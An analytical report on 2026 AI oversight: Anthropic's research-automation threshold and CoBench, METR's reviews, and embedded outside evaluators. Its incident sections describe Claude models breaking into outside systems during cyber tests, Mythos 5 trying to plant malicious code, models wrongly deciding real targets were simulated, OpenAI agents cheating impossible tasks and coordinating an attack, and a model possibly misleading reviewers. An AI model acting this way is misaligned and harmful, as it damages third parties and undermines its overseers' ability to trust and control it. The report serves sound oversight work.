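CoBench is built from problems that Anthropic's staff ran into in their work and eventually solved. A model gets credit for finding a problem's root cause. The company left out the problems that Claude Mythos Preview could already diagnose reliably, so a score of 60 per cent means that a model diagnosed 60 per cent of the harder problems that remained.

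The table shows the models' CoBench scores from thezvi's commentary alongside their scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. The index scores come from 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), a Chinese news article that credits them to a social media user.

| Model | CoBench | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% | 158.91 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% | 161.29 |
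| Model 2 | 62.8% | 162.79 |

Mythos 5 is ahead of Mythos Preview on the index but behind it on CoBench. The filter makes the CoBench result more surprising, because it removed the problems that Mythos Preview handled well, which should have put that model at a disadvantage. Mythos 5 may be worse at this kind of detective work, or the test may be so noisy that a gap of four or five points means little. If it is that noisy, the eight-point gap between Mythos Preview and Model 2 also deserves some caution.

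Anthropic compares these scores with a mark of 85 per cent. According to thezvi, this is the level at which the company thinks a model could fully substitute for its research staff. 新智元 describes it as the success rate of Anthropic's own researchers on the same problems. Both could be true if Anthropic set the mark at the human score. The difference matters because somebody could repeat the measurement of a human baseline, while a level chosen by judgement has the same weakness as February's mark of 0.6, which Anthropic had to set aside as soon as a model crossed it.

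CoBench is still an improvement on the survey. Its problems come from real work and have right answers, and the scores leave room for stronger models. But it measures only part of a researcher's job, because somebody had already noticed each problem and decided it was worth solving. In February the staff had said that the model was bad at this kind of prioritising. A model might pass 85 per cent and still be unable to run a research project, or speed up research a great deal while scoring well below that.

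The test's headroom may not last. Model 2 scored about 22 points below the mark, and fewer than three more gains as large as the one from Mythos Preview to Model 2 would close the gap. Outsiders also can't rerun the test as Project Zero reran Meta's, because its problems come from inside Anthropic.

### The reworded threshold

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research in the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the part about acceleration as two conditions. The first is that Anthropic sees its models' overall capabilities improve, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the speedup plausibly comes from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in computing power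 or other inputs.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's output. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, explains why with a simple model. AI improves because companies use more computing power for training and because researchers find better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour:

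speed of discovery ∝ √labour

Researchers would then need to do four to nine times as much work (2² to 3²). Cotra thinks the true figure is higher after several months of fast progress, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner.

The same formula can be applied to the February survey, in which the median respondent thought Opus 4.6 had doubled productivity. That would make discovery √2, or about 1.4, times as fast, and overall progress would speed up by less. The staff's estimates therefore suggest that Anthropic was well short of doubling its pace of progress in February. METR's doubts about such estimates apply here too, and the formula is only a rough guide.

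In its August report, Anthropic called the doubling "a potential early warning", not a sign that the danger had arrived. Its greatest fear is that automated research could speed itself up and achieve within a year what would otherwise take 1,000 to 10 billion times as much computing power.

Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold. The Next Web reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products, and that this had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. On the capability index, the Opus models were on the trend line from earlier progress, and the Mythos models were several months ahead of it. Anthropic did not think that help from AI had caused that jump. thezvi found it hard to reconcile a nearly straight line with the amount of work AI was now doing, and so did not find the index very reassuring.

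This threshold covers METR's scenario of people directing research that AI carries out, which the February argument failed to cover. Its drawback as an early warning is that a company needs months of data to be sure that progress has doubled, and then has to work out why. Anthropic can act sooner if it "expects" a doubling, but an expectation is much easier to dispute than a test score.

METR had said that a comparison between fields was missing. Anthropic has now made one, but it depends on very few people's impressions. One person Anthropic interviewed estimated that AI had sped up robotics research by 10 per cent. Estimates for biotechnology suggested that language models had not yet changed much, because physical work takes so long. Anthropic also looked at energy, semiconductors, weapons, neurotechnology and nanotechnology, where it was mostly too early to see an effect.

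### What the review can take credit for

The two corrections to the February report are the clearest effects of METR's review. METR found the errors, Anthropic supplied the details, and METR wrote the second version of its review on the understanding that Anthropic would fix the errors.

The larger changes probably have other causes, which were already visible in the February report, before METR began its review. Anthropic wrote there that it hoped to develop new ways to assess research ability, "especially as current methods saturate", and CoBench looks like the result of that plan. The plots of the pace of progress already existed. Anthropic's policy also already covered AI that could be dangerous before it automated everything. It recommended protections for models that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. METR noticed that the report's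 argument did not address dramatic acceleration.

Even the list of other fields partly predates the review, since the same policy gave energy, robotics and weapons development as examples. METR may have persuaded Anthropic to look into them sooner or to record its findings. But Anthropic would have needed better evidence in August anyway, because Model 2 was stronger than Opus 4.6 and the old tests were useless for both.

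Anthropic similarly said that it was less confident because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability and it was seeing early signs of acceleration.

### The outsiders' tests run out too

In May, METR could fall back on its own measurements, but this was getting harder by the next month, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before release. METR (2026) tried to set a quick upper bound on the model's abilities by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but could not. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone.

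METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure and which information mattered. METR also relied on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

Model 2 was even harder for outsiders to judge because Anthropic kept it for internal use, and they could not learn from months of public use. By the summer, both outside sources of evidence that had reassured METR about Opus 4.6 were therefore weaker or gone, and reviewers needed to see much more of Anthropic's own evidence to check its conclusion.

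METR got that evidence for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared on 5 November. Anthropic had given the reviewers a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data as part of a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version of that study, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

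METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

These two findings are compatible, because the threshold is meant to be crossed before things become dangerous. "Plausible" is also weaker than "probable", so METR was not saying that Anthropic was wrong. Still, this disagreement is more serious than anything in the May review, because in November METR doubted whether Anthropic was right about its own threshold. In May it had accepted that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, and had objected to how Anthropic showed this.

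Whether Anthropic's models have reached the threshold matters because its policy lists protections that it plans to complete by then. They include ambitious projects to secure its models against the world's best-resourced attackers and systematic checks of how its models behave. In August, thezvi thought that Anthropic was not close to finishing the whole list. A company in that position has an incentive to conclude that it hasn't crossed the threshold yet. Nothing suggests that this influenced Anthropic's judgement, but it is a good reason for someone else to check.

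Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. On 1 September, it wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the new model's effect on the speed of research was "in line with current trends". In early November, according to Cotra, it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. If METR is right to suspect that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July, the company was still describing it as ahead more than three months later.

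METR (2026) examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research but thought it unlikely. Under February's argument, that would have been grounds for calling the risk low, but it doesn't answer the main question under the July threshold.

### The same complaint about misalignment

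In October METR published a review of another section of the August report, on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers would not accept). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions during Anthropic's publication check.

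Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The last point is the most damaging, because a check is only informative if its result would have been different in a more dangerous situation. In an invented example, there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is high, and a check gives a result of "low" 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low and 80 per cent of the time when it is high. After a "low" result, the chance that the risk is high falls only to about 8.6 per cent. If the check missed a high risk just 5 per cent of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.6 per cent. The February survey had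 this fault in an extreme form, since a staff that put the chance at 45 per cent would have produced the same published result as one that put it at 2 per cent.

METR's agreement in October also holds only for a limited time. If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because of what they can't yet do, the company has to make the case again for every stronger model. In June, METR had already failed to find the upper limit of what Mythos 5 could do.

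## Cyber tests that reached real computers by mistake

Mythos 5 was also one of four Claude models that got into other organisations' computers in 2026 while Anthropic was testing their hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online. The earliest case was in January, but neither Anthropic nor the contractor that built the tests noticed any of the cases until late July. Anthropic went looking only after a competitor admitted to a similar incident. It missed the January case at first, and found it while collecting records to hand to METR.

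### The first search

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder reported that at least a week passed before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

Anthropic started checking its own cyber tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company stopped all its cyber tests on the day the review began, and by the next day it had found three cases involving six runs and three outside organisations. It notified the contractor and the organisations on 27 July. When it published its account on 30 July, it had made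 contact with two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in an environment run by Irregular, a company that builds such tests for AI developers. Anthropic blamed the open internet connection on a misunderstanding between the two companies. It thought the companies could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the runs live and reading more of the records afterwards. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could search.

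Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare, and reviewers must also recognise it when they read it. If they read one in a hundred of the 141,006 runs, chosen at random, they have about a 6 per cent chance of getting at least one of the six. If they read one in ten, the chance is 47 per cent.

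### How a fourth case surfaced

When Anthropic published the first three cases, it was already discussing an outside review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did and wrote. In August, while gathering those transcripts, Anthropic found a group of runs its July search had missed that also had internet access. In one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic disclosed this fourth incident on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

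In its July search, Anthropic had to identify the runs that might have been online and then look for trouble in them, and either step could fail. It relied on AI agents because there were so many records and it wanted to disclose quickly, but the agents missed the whole group of runs that included the January case. Reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have found that case, because it wasn't among them. The results also showed no sign of the gap, because missing runs and harmless runs both go unflagged.

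Preparing the records for METR was a different job because Anthropic needed a complete set that an outsider could use. Its staff presumably had to go back to where the records were stored and account for what was there. Anthropic does not describe exactly how they noticed the missing group, but it says they found it during this work. This is unusually direct evidence that outside scrutiny improved a check, even though METR did not discover the case itself, because Anthropic found it only when it had to hand over the records.

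Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These transcripts included many tests unrelated to hacking, as well as records from training. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

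Finding the known cases again is a useful check, though Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the search. Relying on Claude as the reviewer is a weakness. Anthropic tested some of its new automated monitors on the first three incidents and found that they would have missed the one it considered most worrying, which involved Mythos 5. Human reviewers can't easily make up for this, because if they read 3,000 of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found nothing, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, or some 9,000 cases.

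Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they thought the real systems were part of the exercise. It had also taken some comfort in the newest model stopping once it recognised that its target was real. In September, after restarting the models from various points in the records, Anthropic concluded that they had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The newest model had carried on in most of the restarts, so its decision to stop "may have been a lucky outcome". Anthropic regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

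The quick July report was therefore too reassuring about both the number of incidents and their cause. Anthropic credits its own longer analysis for the second correction, and there is no sign that METR prompted it.

### The UK institute reports on itself

On 28 July, the day after Anthropic notified Irregular, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its own research systems and stopped the tests responsible within about an hour. Its *Incident Report*, published a week later, found that models had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

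Unlike Anthropic, AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, to see what they could do with the tools a human attacker would have. It accepted much of the blame. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reassessed it quickly enough. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible to complete as intended. But AISI said this did not fully explain what happened, because a model sometimes misbehaved even when it had everything it needed.

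The summer's incidents seem unlikely to have been a stunt to show off powerful models, though Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that some commentators wondered whether they were. GitHub, which hosts the software project, confirmed to AISI that some of the activity had broken its rules, and Hugging Face went to the FBI before OpenAI knew what its models had done.

UK AISI followed up on 23 October with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which turned from the institute's mistakes to the model's behaviour. The technical report behind it, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes simulated versions of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would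 harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though less prominently. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a simulation. By that standard, Anthropic accepted its models' explanation too quickly in July.

A government evaluator that investigates its own test has a conflict of interest, because blaming the model takes blame off the test. AISI's August report is frank enough to ease much of this worry. Anthropic, the model's developer, has the opposite incentive. It published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day as AISI's October account, and had already accepted in August that both its own incidents and AISI's partly reflected problems with its models. But neither organisation is neutral, and AISI said in August that it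 also intended to have METR review the incident independently.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how much an outsider's findings can depend on time and data. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, carried out the investigation. OpenAI at first gave them two days on its premises, starting on the evening of 29 July, then invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August.

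They found that about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI then gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. OpenAI selected these by a simpler rule, which covered any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Anthropic could have tried a similar check in July by picking test runs it knew had taken place and seeing whether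 its search included them.

METR initially thought that a word that kept appearing in the messages was the name of a project phase. On the third visit, it learned that the word was usually the name of an agent, one of the main organisers. If METR had published after the planned two days, its report would have included this mistake.

OpenAI and METR limited the investigation to seven questions, including what instructions the agents had received, how they had reasoned and whether the test had contributed to the incident. METR could not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. It also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers.

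Most of the transcripts were so long that the investigators could not read everything themselves in six days, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

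METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had over 100. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stood by its findings, but this worry may have softened the report's tone.

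METR's later agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks with an option to extend, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

| | Anthropic | UK AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Allowed deliberately | Meant to be blocked |
| Extent | 7 runs | 10 of 122 runs | About 700 agents |
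| Longest delay before discovery | About seven months | About three days | At least a week |
| METR's investigation | Eight weeks, extendable | Scope still under discussion in August | Six days |

### New rules for testing

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months. It resumed most testing around 1 October, after tightening its control of internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

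Under Anthropic's new rules, which it also gave to outside testers, cyber tests should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also tell the model what is off limits as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if somebody has left a connection open. If the model has instead been told "You do not have internet access", it may treat whatever it reaches through that connection as part of the simulation.

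Testers must now also confirm that a task can be solved. An impossible task in a coding benchmark mostly lowers the score, but in a hacking test it can lead a model to look for a workaround. METR found that the OpenAI agents that first started looking for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks by accident. Some of AISI's and Anthropic's models had also been unable to reach their targets as intended, or had wrongly concluded that they couldn't.

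Anthropic added live monitoring and expanded its automated checks of past records. It built a program that ends a run and alerts a person if a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets online. When the company checked recent internal tests, it found more set-up faults that models had used, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

Anthropic also added a test of how models behave when the set-up is faulty and the task has no permitted solution. In these simulations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what the figures imply for real systems.

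Anthropic had spent months strengthening its own security, and wrote that this work had missed "third-party evaluations above all", meaning tests run by contractors. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the new rules, but has not explained how it will check that they comply. The rules set no deadline for telling outsiders that a model has entered their systems. Anthropic has not disclosed how many runs it missed in July, or what it and Irregular had misunderstood. Irregular promised a white paper on the incidents, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

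## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR's team in for two days at a time and chose the first records the team saw. On 12 September 2026, about two weeks after METR published its account, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access closer to an employee's. By mid-October, six METR staff were working inside Anthropic. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, on narrower terms.

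### Why evaluators want to be inside

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch some of the worst problems. A company often uses a model internally long before customers get it, and a model with bad aims could do damage then, for example by tampering with its successor's training. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack also arose much earlier in development than outside testers normally look.

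Many risks depend on the company as much as on the model. To assess them, an outsider needs to know whether the company's monitoring covers every place where people use the model, and what staff do when it raises an alarm. The gap in Anthropic's biology filters on its contractors' platforms was one such problem.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only because it has noticed a test gets the same score as one that always behaves well. An evaluator inside the company can look for signs of this difference in records of ordinary use, earlier versions of the model, and its raw chain of thought (the unedited reasoning it writes before answering).

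Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The argument for embedding is also stronger for some tests than for others. SecureBio can learn a lot about a model's knowledge of virology from a week with a helpful-only version. But outsiders can't test a model that a company never releases unless the company lets them in, and they can't tell from asking the model questions whether AI is speeding up the company's research.

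### From approval to redaction

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. A tester could use its results in non-commercial research only after OpenAI had approved the text in writing. The contracts defined confidential information to include OpenAI's unreleased models, everything the tester discovered by using them, and the terms of the contract. If OpenAI stopped a tester from publishing, these terms, read literally, would also stop the tester from explaining what had happened. OpenAI did approve reports by METR, Apollo and the testing company Irregular, and one excerpt lifted confidentiality after two years for anything that wasn't a trade secret.

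In its early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR dropped the requirement that companies approve what it publishes. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could use in the public report. METR sent the companies the public report a week before publication as a courtesy, and made small corrections in response to their comments.

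In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can still require certain redactions.

OpenAI's November agreements are with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the inner workings of models). The table compares the four sets of terms.

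| | OpenAI's contracts, 2025 | METR's pilot, early 2026 | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | OpenAI's four assessors, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Tests of models before release | Risks from AI agents used inside four companies | Risks from Anthropic's models | A set topic for each assessor |
| Duration | Not in the published excerpts | One month | Under way by mid-October | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
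| Access | Models close to release, and more if a test needed it | Best internal models, with raw reasoning and non-public information | "Employee-like" | Selected models, records and staff |
| Payment | Offered, whatever the result | METR takes none | METR takes none, but gets free use of models | Transluce takes none, but OpenAI covers computing |
| Company's power to block publication | Yes | No, but a company could quit unannounced | No | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
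| Redaction | Anything confidential | Any non-public fact about the company | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information |
| Right to say what is missing | None in the excerpts | Used only for redactions METR judged highly relevant | Yes | Yes |

Companies have generally given up control over evaluators' conclusions but kept control over the evidence. Progress has been uneven. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

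### Findings and limits

Apollo places great importance on what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. An evaluator can have this right without the right to publish its findings, and vice versa.

Suppose an evaluator asks for the records of ten training runs, gets four, and finds no sabotage in them. If it may publish only its findings, it will report that it found no sabotage in the runs it examined. If it may also describe the limits on its access, it can add that the company withheld the other six, which should make readers much less reassured. If one of the ten runs contained sabotage, a random selection of four would miss it 60 per cent of the time, and a company that chose the four itself could leave that run out.

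Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It may not publish any results about that model, but it can tell the public that this restriction exists. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce also promises to list what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than OpenAI's management will read them, though the public won't.

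If outside evaluators have the right to describe the limits on their access, the company has some reason to grant more of it, since a list of refusals is embarrassing. Readers can also use these descriptions to judge how much to trust a finding, but the descriptions can't replace the missing evidence.

The right is also easy to weaken. In METR's pilot, a company could withdraw without METR telling anyone, as long as the company hadn't yet approved the use of its non-public information. The report covers four companies, and readers can't tell whether a fifth started and left when the results looked bad. METR also mentioned redactions only when it thought they mattered a great deal to its conclusions, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. Companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

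### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its November assessment, METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from AI. The work began on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team, and ended on 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR also studied internal benchmark scores, staff numbers, the use of AI and the computing power used for training.

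*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests but gave METR more than METR had expected. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It checked Anthropic's records rather than running its own tests.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is for well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

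The main published evidence is Anthropic's index of its models' capabilities, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's estimates from it vary a lot with the method:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

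The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and how to model the difficulty of the tasks, and METR thought most of the alternative statistical models fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which could make the later speedup look larger than it was. METR thought the figure across all developers might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

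METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speedup. If the pace of progress has exactly doubled and the causes simply add up, then without AI Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. If AI's true share were 30 per cent, that figure would be 1.7, and hiring or better methods would explain most of the change. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training.

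The share matters because a doubling counts towards Anthropic's early-warning threshold only if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold, did not take part in the study and saw only the redacted, public version of the report.

METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

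Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. But it did not show how close the result was, and nobody could have learned this from the published report. This is the best evidence so far that an evaluator inside a company can correct the public record.

### Why Anthropic removed the evidence

METR disclosed at the start of its assessment that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR reported this reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

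Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

It is hard for anyone outside to say how many of the redactions this justifies.

 

The argument has some force, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to every competitor, and Amodei had just called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic also had a commercial reason for secrecy. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. The same redaction can serve both purposes, so readers can't tell from the stated reason which one led to a particular redaction.

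The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version. If Congress kept it secret, people with no stake in Anthropic could read the evidence without competitors seeing it.

### What a reader can still check

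Readers can check the estimate of the pace better than the explanation for it. METR published a chart that includes scores for unreleased models, so anyone can fit a different line to the points or leave some of them out. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone are consistent with Claude Mythos being a single jump and the underlying pace staying the same. The unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend. But outsiders can't measure those models, and METR took the scores from Anthropic. If Anthropic later releases one of them, other testers can check its score.

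The 80 per cent figure is almost impossible to check, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI was the main cause. METR also saw no obstacle that would stop research from speeding up further, which may be its most alarming finding. Readers have to take that finding on trust, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly where the argument depends on hidden material. However, METR said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. The published disagreement within the team also helps, because withholding doubts as well as evidence would make the report's conclusions look far more certain than they should.

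### Altman's promise and OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers felt OpenAI's November programme fell far short of this.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a separate job for each assessor. Six people from Apollo will look for signs that models work against their developers' control. METR will set its own priorities for examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will study the models' inner workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. None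 of these first assessments focuses on the tests of biological or hacking ability that OpenAI uses under its safety policy.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking to employees helps evaluators learn what they have missed.

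If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the most important safety claims.

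The critics are right about the promise. Even Transluce, which has reason to be polite about its host, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that the programme may satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But he says OpenAI appears to be retreating from Altman's stronger pledge, which its announcement did not mention. He still welcomes the programme and thinks the assessors were well chosen.

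The narrow terms will not necessarily make the assessments poor. Full records of one large training run may be more useful to METR than four months of open access to the whole company. But OpenAI helps decide where the evaluators look, and the most serious problem may be somewhere else. In the summer, Anthropic's search for runaway cyber tests missed a whole group of runs because nobody had included them. A fixed scope could cause a similar omission, and an employee who knew about the missing records would be most likely to point it out.

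### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, raising the question of whether employees dare to speak to evaluators. The company accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack.

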